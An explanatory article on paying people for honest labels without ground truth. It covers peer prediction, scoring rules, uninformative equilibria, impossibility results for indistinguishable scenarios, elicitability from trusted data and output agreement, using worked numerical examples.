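# Why truthful labels cannot be elicited without ground truth when honest and dishonest reporting look the same

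## How can anyone be paid for honest labels that nobody can check?

Information elicitation without verification is the problem, studied in game theory and statistics, of how to pay people for honest answers that the payer cannot check. Editors face it when they ask referees whether a paper is good, and companies face it when they pay strangers to label photographs. A correct answer may exist but be too expensive to find, or it may become known too late to be used in setting pay. Questions of taste may have no correct answer. The payer can still compare people's answers with each other, and over the past two decades economists and computer scientists have developed many ways to base pay on these comparisons. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of them.

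These methods rely on two people who look at the same thing usually seeing something similar. That alone often lets a payer make honesty each person's best choice, as long as the others are honest too. But the methods cannot deter some kinds of dishonesty. Honest answers in one possible situation may have exactly the same form and frequencies as dishonest answers in another, and then no payment that depends only on the answers can favour honesty in both.

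### Two reporters, one item

Suppose two people each label the same item "good" or "bad". The item has a correct label, the *ground truth*, which the payer never observes. A reporter's *signal* is what she privately sees or believes about the item, and her *report* is what she tells the payer. The two may differ. A *reporting strategy* is a rule that turns each possible signal into a report. It may involve chance. For example, a reporter could say "good" whenever her signal is good and toss a coin to choose her report whenever it is bad. Without chance, there are only four strategies: report honestly, swap the labels, always say "good", or always say "bad".

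The *information structure* is the joint probability distribution of all reporters' signals and, where there is one, the ground truth. Suppose the two reporters' signals have these probabilities:

| | Peer sees good | Peer sees bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter sees good** | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| **Reporter sees bad** | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Each reporter sees good with probability 0.65, and her own signal is a clue to what her peer saw. If she saw good, the chance that her peer did too is 0.50/0.65, or 0.769. If she saw bad, the chance that her peer saw good is 0.15/0.35, or 0.429. A payer can use the peer's report to reward honesty only if these two probabilities differ. Researchers call this condition *stochastic relevance*, meaning that different signals lead a reporter to different beliefs about the others' signals.

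The calculation assumes that both reporters start from the same table and that each knows the other does. Game theorists call such shared starting beliefs a *common prior*. This is a strong assumption, and Lehmann points to public data sets in which respondents' starting beliefs about the same quantity were very different.

A *mechanism* is the set of questions the payer asks and the rule that turns all the answers into payments. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) model the lack of ground truth by restricting that rule. Payments may depend on the reports, and perhaps on the information structure, but never on the true state of the world. Each reporter in these models wants the largest expected payment and does not care what the payer does with the labels.

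Because one reporter's pay depends on what another says, the two are playing a game. The usual notion of a stable outcome is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per reporter, such that no reporter can raise her expected payment by changing her own strategy, given her signal and the others' strategies. A mechanism is *strictly truthful* if honest reporting is each reporter's only best choice when all the others are honest. A flat fee is not strictly truthful, because it makes every strategy a best choice. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, also want mechanisms to be *detail-free*, meaning that payments are set without knowledge of the information structure.

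### Scoring a forecast against the truth

The payer's job is much easier when the truth comes out in the end. Suppose a forecaster states a probability q that an item is good, and everyone later learns whether it is. The payer gives her 1 minus the squared error, which is 1 − (1 − q)² if the item turns out good and 1 − q² if it turns out bad. If she actually believes the probability is p, her expected pay is

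1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on what she says, and it is zero exactly when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects to be paid 0.79 if she says so and 0.70 if she claims to be certain. If the payer subtracted the plain error instead of its square, she would expect 0.58 for saying 0.7 and 0.70 for claiming certainty, so she would gain by exaggerating.

A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most, on average, only by reporting her actual belief. Examples include the squared-error formula, a form of the Brier score, and the logarithmic formula, which pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. When the truth is known, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever anyone else does, at least for people who care only about their average pay. Lehmann therefore considers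 scoring rules superior whenever the truth is available, and would compare people's reports with one another when it is not.

### Scoring a forecast against a peer

A payer who can't check reports against the truth could compare two people's reports and reward both when they agree, but this can pay more for a dishonest report than an honest one. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, gives the example of a passenger on an airline with an excellent reputation, whose plane was eight hours late and whose baggage went missing. The passenger knows that most people have good flights with this airline, so a bad rating will probably not match the next one, and a dishonest good rating has the higher expected payment.

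In the table above, a reporter who saw bad thinks it a little more likely than not (0.571) that her peer also saw bad, so paying for agreement would happen to work. It fails in a slightly different example from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), where reporters also see good 65 percent of the time, but a reporter who saw bad puts the chance that her peer saw good at 0.54. If she were paid for agreement, she would say "good" every time.

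Their remedy, which they named *peer prediction*, treats a report as a forecast. The reporter only hands in a label. The payer, who knows the information structure, works out what a person with that signal would expect of her peer. In the running example a report of "good" becomes the forecast that the peer will say "good" with probability 0.769, and a report of "bad" becomes the forecast 0.429. The payer then scores the forecast against what the peer actually says. With 1 minus the squared error as the score, the payments are:

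| | Peer says "good" | Peer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter says "good"** | 0.947 | 0.408 |
| **Reporter says "bad"** | 0.673 | 0.816 |

Suppose the peer is honest. A reporter who saw good expects 0.769 × 0.947 + 0.231 × 0.408 = 0.822 if she says "good" and 0.706 if she lies. A reporter who saw bad expects 0.755 if she is honest and 0.639 if she lies. In both cases honesty earns 0.116 more, which is the square of the difference between the two forecasts. Averaged over both signals, an honest reporter earns 0.799.

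The general proof by Miller and colleagues works the same way. If the peer is honest, her report is an event to forecast, and a strictly proper scoring rule gives the highest expected pay to the forecast that the reporter actually holds. Stochastic relevance ensures that a false label would commit the reporter to a different forecast, so lying always lowers her expected pay, which makes the mechanism strictly truthful. It also protects people who think they are in the minority, because a report of "bad" implies only that the peer is less likely to say "good" than before, not that she will say "bad" too. In their example, which uses the logarithmic rule, a reporter who saw "bad" expects a score of −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she reports "good", even though her peer will probably disagree with her.

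Looking at an item takes effort, and the payer can compensate for it by scaling up all the payments. Against an honest peer, a reporter who never looks does best by saying "good", which earns her 0.758 points on average. Looking and then reporting honestly earns 0.799, about 0.041 more. If she needs ten cents to make looking worthwhile, paying $2.50 a point is just enough. Miller and colleagues also scale up payments to outweigh outside interests, such as a reviewer's wish to be kind to a friend who owns the restaurant.

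Peer prediction is not detail-free, because the payer must have the table of probabilities. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. But Faltings wrote in 2023 that nobody had ever used the method in practice, because the payer must know what reporters believe after seeing the item, and those beliefs must be the same for all reporters.

### Everybody says "good"

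Under peer prediction, honesty is the best reply to honesty, but it may not be the best reply to other strategies. If a reporter expects her peer to say "good" about every item, she earns 0.947 by saying "good" and 0.673 by saying "bad", whatever she saw. So "always say good" is also an equilibrium, and it pays each reporter 0.947 per item, while honesty pays 0.799 on average. "Always say bad" is a third equilibrium and pays 0.816, which is also more than honesty pays. Reporters can follow either strategy without looking at the items.

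With two labels and one peer, any payments that give people a strict reason to report honestly will pay two reporters more if they always give the same label. Jurca and Faltings (2014) show this in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. If one label paid at least as much as the other whatever the peer said, nobody would have a strict reason to give the other label. So each label must pay more than the other for one of the peer's two possible reports. Since the signals tend to agree, "good" must pay more when the peer says "good", and "bad" must pay more when the peer says "bad". The highest of the four payments therefore always goes to two reporters who give the same label. If both give that label every time, they always collect the highest payment, while honest reporters collect an average of all four.

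In their example, customers review a plumber. Four in five plumbers are good. Good plumbers satisfy 90 percent of customers, and bad ones satisfy 15 percent. A review earns $1.54 if it is positive and matches another customer's, $2.62 if it is negative and matches, and nothing if it doesn't match. An honest customer expects to earn $1.34 after good work and $1.60 after bad work, or about $1.40 on average. If every customer complains regardless of the work, each earns $2.62.

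Waggoner and Chen show that any mechanism with a finite list of possible reports has an equilibrium in which the payer learns nothing. If the reporters ignore their signals, the mechanism becomes an ordinary game with finitely many moves, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. This is also an equilibrium of the original mechanism, because a reporter whose peers ignore their signals gains nothing by using her own. The reporters may answer at random in this equilibrium, and it may not pay them well.

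People do find strategies that pay more than honesty. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, recruited more than 3,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In most of their games, three or four players each privately received one of two kinds of candy, over 20 or 30 rounds, and told a clown which kind they had. One payment table gives 1.20 or 1.50 to players who all name the same candy every time and 0.91 to honest players. In games where constant answers had this kind of advantage, a majority of players settled on giving the same answer every time. Most players told the truth throughout when their pay didn't depend on peer prediction.

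The experiment made coordination easy. Players saw summaries of one another's past claims, the tutorial stated that any claim was acceptable, and honesty took no more effort than lying. The results therefore show that people can learn to exploit the payments, but not how often a labeller who answers only once would do so.

### Misreporting that shows and misreporting that does not

A payer with more reporters can fix this fault by no longer paying most for unanimity. Jurca and Faltings compare each report with at least three others and pay the most when all but one of those others agree with it. They also show why three is the minimum. The payment depends on how many of the other reports are "good". To keep honesty attractive, "bad" must pay more than "good" at one count, and "good" must pay more at some higher count. To stop everyone from giving the same answer, the other reports must be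 split at both counts. Two other reports are split only when exactly one is "good", whereas three are split when either one or two are "good", which provides the two counts needed.

Gao and colleagues built such payments for groups of four. In one of their payment tables, players who all give the same answer every time get 0.15 each, while honest players expect 0.50. In another, a player who breaks from an otherwise unanimous group gets 0.90 instead of 0.80, so unanimity is not an equilibrium. It is still an equilibrium for three players always to name one candy and the fourth always to name the other, but a group that cannot talk would find that harder to arrange. In the experiment, the repaired payments discouraged constant answers but did not make players honest, so an equilibrium may not predict how people play.

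In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) keep the original method with a carefully chosen scoring rule and add a fine. A reporter pays it whenever all the other reporters give the same answer. Her own report cannot affect the fine, so the fine doesn't change her incentives. People who have agreed on a constant answer pay it every time, while honest people in a large enough group rarely do. If the share of satisfied customers could lie anywhere between a half and nine tenths, 30 reporters are enough to make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. Faltings notes that methods that compare answers across many items can cut the pay for constant answers to zero.

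These repairs all work because constant answers can be detected in the data. In the running example, honest reporters disagree on 30 percent of items, while reporters who always say "good" never disagree. Honest reporters would all say "good" every time only if every item looked good to all of them, and then their labels would not be worth buying.

If both reporters swap the labels, they still disagree on 30 percent of items, but both say "good" on 20 percent and both say "bad" on 50 percent. A payer who knows the information structure expects 50 percent "good" and 20 percent "bad", and so can tell that something is wrong. Without that knowledge, the payer can't tell, because two honest reporters with a worse batch of items would produce the same proportions.

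## Why does every payment rule fail when two situations produce the same observations?

Compare the two pairs whose reports the payer could not tell apart: the honest reporters with a worse batch of items, and those who swap the labels on a better one. Under the peer-prediction payments of the running example, each honest reporter would earn, per item,

0.20 × 0.947 + 0.15 × 0.408 + 0.15 × 0.673 + 0.50 × 0.816 = 0.760.

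Each swapper would earn the same, because the sum doesn't depend on what anyone saw. If the payer changes the four payments, the total will still be equal for both pairs.

The same holds for any payment rule. Let x stand for everything the payer observes, P(x) for its probability and f(x) for the payment to one reporter. Her expected payment is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all possible x. If every x has the same probability in two situations, her expected payment is the same in both, whatever f is. This includes a rule that fits a statistical model to all the reports and pays according to the result, because the payment is still a function of x. Randomness doesn't help either. If the payer tosses a coin to choose between two rules, the expected payment for each x is the average of the two payments, which is also a function of x.

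Asking about more items makes the record x longer. If the items are independent and each one produces the same reports with the same probabilities in both situations, then any given record x also has the same probability in both, however many items it covers.

### Almost the same observations

Two real situations rarely produce exactly the same distribution of observations. Statisticians measure the gap between two distributions P and Q by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If there are finitely many possible observations, this distance equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all observations x. If all payments lie between 0 and B, the expected payments under P and Q differ by at most B times this distance.

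The rule that favours P the most pays B for every observation that is more likely under P than under Q, and nothing for any other. Its expected payment is higher under P than under Q by B times the total extra probability that P gives to those observations. That extra probability is the total variation distance between P and Q.

Suppose the swappers had a slightly different batch, so that both said "good" on 22 percent of items and both said "bad" on 48 percent. The distance between their reports and the honest pair's would be 0.02. With payments of up to $1 an item, no rule that pays for each item separately could make the two pairs' average earnings differ by more than two cents an item. Over n independent items, the distance can grow to as much as n times its original size, up to a maximum of 1, but a distance of zero stays at zero however many items there are.

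### What the limit depends on

Whether two situations look the same depends partly on what the payer observes. If she could check even a few items herself, her data would differ between the honest pair and the swappers.

It also depends on which worlds, meaning information structures, the payer cannot rule out. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, describe a payer's knowledge as a set of information structures that contains the true one. She doesn't know which one is true, so a single payment rule has to make honesty strictly best in all of them. If she learns that most items are good, she can remove the worse batch from her set, and she then has no honest explanation for a large majority of "bad" reports.

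Finally, whether a payment rule can work depends on which reports count as honest. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, define truthfulness relative to a *query*, which specifies the possible answers and which of them are truthful for each signal. A payer might ask for the signal itself, the category it falls into, or the probability that the item is good. Suppose a person who sorts email can recognise two kinds of spam, but both lead her to the same belief about what her peers will report. The payer then cannot elicit which kind she saw, but the shared belief doesn't matter if the payer only asks whether the message is spam.

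### One world, two signals, one belief

The email sorter's problem arises even when the payer knows the information structure exactly and all the other reporters are honest. If two signals lead a reporter to the same belief about everything else the payer will see, each possible report has the same expected payment after either signal, so a report that is best after one signal is also best after the other. If the honest reports for the two signals differ, honesty can't be her only best choice in both cases.

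Zhang and Chen prove this for every query that requires different answers to different signals, whether or not the payer knows the information structure. The problem does not arise under stochastic relevance, a condition they expect most real situations to satisfy.

When two beliefs are close but not equal, payments can reward honesty only slightly. If the beliefs are a total variation distance d apart and payments lie between 0 and B, then after at least one of the two signals, honesty earns at most B × d more on average than claiming to have seen the other. This is because the advantages of honesty after the two signals sum to the difference, between the two beliefs, in the expected value of the pay for one report minus the pay for the other. That pay difference lies between −B and B, so the sum is at most 2B × d, and the smaller advantage is at most B × d. If d is 0.02 and the payer wants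 honesty to earn ten cents more after each signal, her payments must range over at least $5.

### Honesty in one world, misreporting in another

A payer who doesn't know the information structure has a further problem, even when stochastic relevance holds in every possible world. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and the running example is one of them. In the other, both reporters see good with probability 0.15, both see bad with probability 0.45, and each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.20.

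| Chance that the peer saw good | Running example | Other world |
|---|---|---|
| **If the reporter saw good** | 0.769 | 0.429 |
| **If the reporter saw bad** | 0.429 | 0.308 |

In either world, a payer who knew the probabilities could use peer prediction to make honesty strictly best. But a reporter who thinks her honest peer will say "good" with probability 0.429 saw bad in the running example and good in the other world. If the payer asks only for labels on one item and uses the same payments in both worlds, her expected payment for each report is the same in both. Honesty can't be strictly best in both, because she would have to strictly prefer "bad" in one and "good" in the other.

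Zheng and colleagues turn this into a general condition for questions about a single item. Honesty can be strictly best in every possible world only if any two reporters with the same belief about the others' reports would have the same honest report, even if they are in different worlds. When only one world is possible and the payer asks for signals, the condition reduces to stochastic relevance.

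With many items, the payer could tell these two worlds apart if she trusted the peer, who would say "good" about 65 percent of items in one and 35 percent in the other. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a weaker necessary condition for mechanisms that use many items. In the running example, suppose the items are sorted into two piles by the reporter's label, and the labels are then hidden from the payer. She sees that the peer said "good" about 77 percent of one pile and 43 percent of the other, and she must be able to tell which label belongs to which pile. She can if she knows that the two reporters' signals tend to agree. If they might instead tend to disagree, she can't, however many items there are.

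So far we have assumed that the peers are honest. When everyone might misreport, we have to compare whole groups. Kong and Schoenebeck call an information structure together with everybody's strategies a *scenario*. Two scenarios are *indistinguishable* if the signals in one can be matched with the signals in the other so that matched reporters give the same reports and have the same beliefs about what the others will report. Under any mechanism, reporters then earn the same on average in both scenarios. One set of strategies is also an equilibrium exactly when the other is, because any change of report open to a reporter in one scenario is open to her counterpart in the other, with the same expected payment.

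The honest pair and the swappers fit this definition. In the worse batch, an honest reporter who saw bad says "bad" and thinks her peer will say "bad" with probability 0.50/0.65, or 0.769. In the better batch, a swapper who saw good also says "bad" and thinks her peer will say it with the same probability. Any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium in the worse batch therefore makes swapping an equilibrium in the better one. Kong and Schoenebeck use this fact to prove their theorem about relabelling.

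The requirement about beliefs matters because reporters who earn the same can still have different incentives. Suppose two reporters always see the same thing, which is good 73.7 percent of the time, and each gives the wrong label at random 18.4 percent of the time. Their reports have the same distribution as honest reports in the running example, so both pairs earn 0.799 under the peer-prediction payments. But a careless reporter knows what she saw, and if she saw good, she expects her peer to say "good" with probability 0.816. She would then earn 0.848 by saying "good" and 0.700 by saying "bad", so she does better by reporting what she saw. The payer cannot tell from the data that these reporters are careless, but her payments still give each of them a reason to stop. Swappers have no such reason, because each of them has the same beliefs as an honest reporter in the other batch.

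### What a payer can elicit with trusted data

These arguments show when a payer must fail. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly what a payer can and cannot elicit when she has some trustworthy data of her own. In the paper's model, one analyst has a belief about an unknown quantity, which the payer never observes. After the analyst reports, the payer observes the outcome of an experiment whose probabilities depend on the quantity, and she pays according to the report and the outcome.

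Each belief about the quantity implies a probability for each outcome, which is the average of the outcome's probability over the quantity's possible values, weighted by the analyst's belief. Different beliefs can imply the same outcome distribution. The theorem is that a payer can elicit a piece of information exactly when the outcome distribution determines it. She can therefore give the analyst a strict reason to reveal the difference between two beliefs if and only if they imply different outcome distributions.

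If two beliefs imply the same distribution of outcomes, then each report has the same expected payment under both. So no payment rule can make one report strictly better for an analyst with the first belief and a different report strictly better for an analyst with the second.

For the possible direction, Azrieli and colleagues construct a payment from a list of events whose probabilities together determine the outcome distribution. If there are finitely many outcomes, the list can be the outcomes. After the analyst reports a belief, the payer draws one event at random, giving every event on the list some chance. The payer then pays the squared-error score for the probability that the reported belief implies for that event. The analyst therefore does best if the implied probability is right for every event on the list, which happens only when the report implies the correct outcome distribution.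 Since the analyst cares only about expected pay, the payer can also skip the draw and pay the weighted average of all the scores.

### The drug trial

Azrieli and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a company that has studied a new drug and could falsify its results. A regulator wants to know what the company believes about the share of patients for whom the drug works. The regulator can run a few trials, each on one randomly chosen patient.

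Suppose the company might have either of two beliefs. It may be certain that the drug works for exactly half of all patients. Or it may think that the drug works either for everyone or for no one, with even odds. Both beliefs predict success in a single trial with probability 0.5, so no payment based on one trial can separate them. With two trials, they predict different results:

| Successes in two trials | Certain that it works for half | Even bet on all or none |
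|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **One** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The regulator can now treat the company's report as a forecast that both trials will succeed. Under the squared-error score, a company that is certain of one half expects 0.8125 if it is honest and 0.75 if it claims to hold the other belief. A company that believes in all or none expects 0.75 if it is honest and 0.6875 if it lies.

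One trial is enough to elicit the *mean*, the company's average estimate of the share, because the mean is the probability the company gives to success. Two trials also elicit the *variance*, which measures the company's uncertainty. The probability of two successes is the average of the squared share, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance. In the example, the variance is 0 for the company that is certain and 0.25 for the one that is not, so two trials are enough to reward a company for admitting that it isn't sure. In general, n trials elicit the averages of the share's first n powers.

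A regulator cannot elicit the company's *median* (the value that the true share is equally likely to be above or below) or its *mode* (the value it considers most likely) with any finite number of trials. For example, suppose one company gives a probability of three quarters to the drug working for a third of patients, and one quarter to its working for everyone. Another gives a probability of three quarters to its working for two thirds of patients, and one quarter to its working for no one. Both companies have a mean of one half, and both expect two trials to produce zero, one or two successes with probability one third each. The median and the mode are both one third for the first company and two thirds for the second, but a regulator with two trials cannot pay them to reveal this difference.

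A third trial would separate these two companies, since they give probabilities of 0.278 and 0.222 to three successes, but other pairs of beliefs would then cause the same problem. To prove this for the mode, Azrieli and colleagues start with any two different beliefs that imply the same outcomes and calculate the difference between them at each value. They then add a small multiple of that difference to a third belief, which spreads its probability evenly over all the values. The most likely value is now one where the difference is largest. If they subtract the same multiple instead, the most likely value is one where the difference is smallest. The two new beliefs have different modes but still imply the same outcomes, so the payer cannot elicit the mode. She can elicit it only if no two beliefs imply the same outcomes, in which case she can elicit the whole belief. Azrieli and colleagues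 report that the same is true of the median.

No finite number of trials elicits the whole belief if the share can be any number between 0 and 1, but n − 1 trials are enough if the share has only n possible values. Together, the two companies above consider four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so three trials would be enough if no other value were possible. Even when every share is possible, if the belief is a sufficiently smooth probability curve, the regulator can use n trials to elicit an approximation whose squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

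The form of the data can matter more than the amount. Suppose the analyst has a belief about how many tanks there are, the tanks are numbered from 1 upwards, and the payer will see the number on one tank chosen at random. Under this belief, the chance of seeing number k minus the chance of seeing k + 1 equals the probability that there are exactly k tanks, divided by k. These chances therefore determine the analyst's entire belief, so a single observation is enough to elicit it.

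### Paying for an answer is not the same as finding it

One trial gives a very poor estimate of how well a drug works. It can still make honesty the company's best choice, as long as the company expects a false report to lose it money on average. The payer learns how well the drug works from the report and uses the trial only to set the pay.

Noise therefore does less harm to incentives than to estimates. In one example in *Elicitability*, the payer sees the true trial result 90 percent of the time and a fair coin toss the other 10 percent. If the company's mean is m, it now predicts an observed success with probability 0.05 + 0.9m, which still determines m, although a statistician would always prefer the clean result. Without noise, the payer could offer 2mx − m², where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With noise, she can set x to 1.056 for an observed success and −0.056 for an observed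 failure, and every report has the same expected payment as before. She may need a wider range of payments, which can be a problem if she cannot fine the company.

Noise destroys the incentive to report honestly if the payer sees the true result half the time and the opposite result the other half. The payer then sees a success with probability 0.5 whatever the company believes, so the payer cannot elicit that belief.

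The payer also has a problem if she does not know her laboratory's error rate. Suppose the laboratory either reports results correctly 90 percent of the time or reverses them 90 percent of the time, and the company knows which but she does not. If the laboratory is usually right, a company that expects the drug to work for 90 percent of patients predicts a reported success with probability 0.82. If the laboratory is usually wrong, a company that expects the drug to work for 10 percent makes the same prediction. In either case, a payer who knew the error rate could elicit the company's expected success rate. Peer prediction has the same weakness, and the peer may also be lying.

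More data can improve an estimate without strengthening the incentive. Under the payment 2mx − m², an honest company expects to earn m², and misstating the mean lowers its expected pay by the square of the error. Azrieli and colleagues show that if the regulator ran ten trials and kept the honest company's expected pay the same for every belief, it could not increase the penalty for any of these false reports.

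### A stronger condition from auctions

Economists studied a related problem in auctions before peer prediction existed. A seller would like to charge each bidder the most he is willing to pay, but only the bidder knows that amount. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) identified conditions under which a seller can use what bidders know about each other to earn as much, on average, as if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay. Economists call this extracting the bidders' full *surplus*, because it leaves them with no expected gain.

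She uses a side bet on how keen the other bidders are. Suppose that taking part is worth $10 to a keen bidder and $2 to a lukewarm one. As in the running example, a keen bidder believes his rival is keen with probability 0.769, and a lukewarm bidder believes this with probability 0.429. The seller offers a choice between a flat fee of $10 and a fee of $2 with a compulsory bet, in which the bidder pays $14 if his rival is keen and receives $10.50 if not. A lukewarm bidder expects to break even on the bet, so he pays $2 on average. A keen bidder would expect to lose $8.35 on the bet, so the second contract would cost him $10.35 in expectation, and he prefers the flat fee.

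For this to work whatever the stakes are, the seller needs a bet for each type of bidder on which that type breaks even on average and every other type loses money. The seller then enlarges each bet until no other type will take it. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, give the standard proof that such bets exist when there are finitely many types and no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. They also show that full extraction can fail under the corresponding condition when there are infinitely many types.

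A payer who only wants honest labels needs much less than the seller, who has to control how much an honest person expects to earn. The payer only has to make every lie earn less than the truth. Suppose three signals lead reporters to believe that a peer will say "good" with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Because the three beliefs differ, a payer who knows them can use a strictly proper scoring rule to make honesty strictly best after each signal. But 0.5 is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, so a bet's expected cost at 0.5 is the average of its expected costs at the other two. The seller therefore can't design a bet with an expected cost of zero for the middle type and a positive expected cost for both of the others.

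In the setting of Azrieli and colleagues, the auction condition always fails because an analyst can have any degree of uncertainty. For example, the belief that a drug is equally likely to work for everyone or for no one is an average of two certainties. A regulator can pay the company to reveal its mean, but it cannot in general design the payments so that the company gains nothing from what it knows.

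## When does a reporter have no reason to prefer the honest answer?

A reporter has no strict reason to distinguish two signals in her report if both lead her to the same belief about her peers, as with the email sorter and her two kinds of spam. Stochastic relevance can easily fail in this way when a reporter knows more about the items than her peers do.

Suppose an expert grades items as excellent, good or bad. Her peer is a layman who says only "good" or "bad" and can't tell an excellent item from a good one. She expects him to say "good" with probability 0.8 if the item is excellent or good, and 0.3 if it is bad.

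When the expert says "excellent", the payer gives her $1 if her peer says "good" and nothing otherwise. Saying "excellent" earns her 80 cents on average, whether the item was excellent or only good. If saying "good" earns more, she will say "good" about both kinds of item, and if it earns less, she will say "excellent" about both. Honesty is a best choice only if both reports earn the same on average, for instance because "good" earns a flat 80 cents. But then she would earn just as much on average by swapping the labels or tossing a coin.

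The payer could stop distinguishing excellent items from good ones and ask only whether the item is bad. The expert's beliefs about her peer are then 0.8 after one answer and 0.3 after the other, so peer prediction works. The payer could also look for peers who can see the difference between excellent and good. Suppose one peer in twenty is another expert, who always sees what the first one sees. The peer then says "excellent" about 5 percent of excellent items and never about good ones. If the payer gives the first expert $4 when both say "excellent" and 13 cents when both say "good", then on an excellent item she expects 20 cents for honesty and 10 cents for saying "good". On a good item she expects 10.5 cents for honesty and nothing for saying "excellent". The payer needs a $4 prize to make a ten-cent difference because only one peer in twenty can recognize an excellent item.

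### More questions for the same people

Zhang and Chen prove that a payer cannot do better with a cleverer set of questions. Their proof lets the reporter take any *action* the mechanism offers, as long as the payer can read an answer from it. An action might be a label, a completed questionnaire or a random choice among answers.

The others act on their own signals, so if two of the reporter's possible signals give her the same belief about the others' signals, they also give her the same belief about the others' actions. Each action she could take then has the same expected payment after either signal, so the earlier argument about reports also applies to actions.

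Asking questions over several rounds doesn't help either. A reporter could write down in advance what she would do in every situation, and the payer could carry out the plan for her. The plan is then a single action, so the proof applies to it.

The theorem also covers questions designed to hide the signal. For example, a health survey might ask people who have used illegal drugs to answer "yes" with probability 0.75, and everyone else to answer "yes" with probability 0.25. A single "yes" doesn't reveal whether the person has used drugs. But the payer can't give people a strict incentive to follow these instructions unless users and non-users have different beliefs about what others will say.

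If stochastic relevance does hold, a payer who knows the information structure can always elicit the signals. Zhang and Chen show this with a version of peer prediction that treats each report as a forecast of all the other reports together. Miller and colleagues compared each report with one peer's, so they needed different signals to change the reporter's belief about that one peer. Zhang and Chen's condition is weaker and can hold when that one fails. Suppose a reporter learns only whether two other people saw the same thing, and each of them sees "good" half the time. Whatever she learns, she expects each of them to say "good" with probability 0.5, so no comparison with just one of them can reward her honesty. A payer who looks at both reports can pay her for being right about whether they match.

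### Peers who know nothing

If the peers know nothing about the question, every signal leads the reporter to the same belief about them. Waggoner and Chen use this case to prove that no mechanism can make honesty strictly best in every possible world if its payments don't depend on the information structure.

In Waggoner and Chen's model, the world is in one of finitely many states, and each person's signal tells her which group of states contains the true one. Suppose one reporter can tell some states apart, her peers can't tell any apart, and everybody is honest. The peers learn the same thing in every state, so they report in the same way, and the informed reporter's expected payment for any given report is the same in every state. If her honest report in one state is a best choice there, it is a best choice in all the others too. But Waggoner and Chen consider only questions to which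 no single report is honest in every state, so in some state that report is dishonest and still a best choice.

The proof would also work if the payer knew the information structure. She would know that the peers were ignorant, but she still couldn't use their reports to check the expert. Not knowing the structure matters because she can't rule this world out, so she can't promise that her mechanism will work.

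Waggoner and Chen conclude that expert knowledge is the difficult kind to elicit. Some of it is easy to reward, though. For example, a mechanic may hear an engine fault that no driver would notice. If she expects the drivers to report a breakdown next month, a payer can score her diagnosis against their reports. Payments based on peers' reports fail only for knowledge that doesn't change what the expert expects those peers to say.

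An expert paid a flat fee has no reason to lie, but also has no reason to take care. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that someone filling in a multiple-choice questionnaire may find it easier to tick the first box every time than to work out the honest answer.

### What people report when the payer rewards matches

*Output agreement* pays two people for giving similar answers and requires no knowledge of the information structure. Its best-known example, the ESP Game, has collected labels for more than 100 million images. Two players see the same picture and score points when both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" instead, because her partner may not know the word "woodcock".

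Waggoner and Chen show that output agreement can elicit *common knowledge*. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If both players can always tell a dog from other animals, it is common knowledge whether the picture shows a dog, but the breed is not common knowledge if only one of them can recognise a dachshund.

When both players give the answer that would be correct for someone with only their common knowledge, their answers match and they earn the highest possible payment. If closer answers always earn more, a player who switches to any other answer earns less, so this is a strict equilibrium. Without assumptions about the information structure, no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium that uses more than common knowledge, because it's always possible that one player knows things the other can't see.

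Common knowledge can be much less than what each person knows. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, Amanda and Ben must say whether a hidden symbol is more likely to be a star or a triangle. They earn 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **Symbol** | Star | Triangle | Triangle |
| **What Amanda learns** | State 1 | State 2 or 3 | State 2 or 3 |
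| **What Ben learns** | State 1 or 2 | State 1 or 2 | State 3 |

In state 3, both know that the symbol is a triangle. But Amanda can't be sure that Ben knows, because she thinks the state might be 2, and in state 2 Ben would think it might be 1. Similar doubts connect each state to the next, so the two have no common knowledge beyond the probabilities they started with. A triangle is more likely under those probabilities, at 0.60, so in the common-knowledge equilibrium both always say "triangle".

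They might not get there if they start by considering honest answers. Ben's honest answer in states 1 and 2 is "star", because it is correct with probability 0.40/0.75, or 0.533. When Amanda knows that the state is 2 or 3, she thinks it is 2 with probability 0.35/0.60, or 0.583. She therefore expects an honest Ben to say "star", and does better by also saying "star", even though she knows the symbol is a triangle. She then says "star" in every state, and Ben's best reply is to do the same. They always collect the full payment but are wrong 60 percent of the time.

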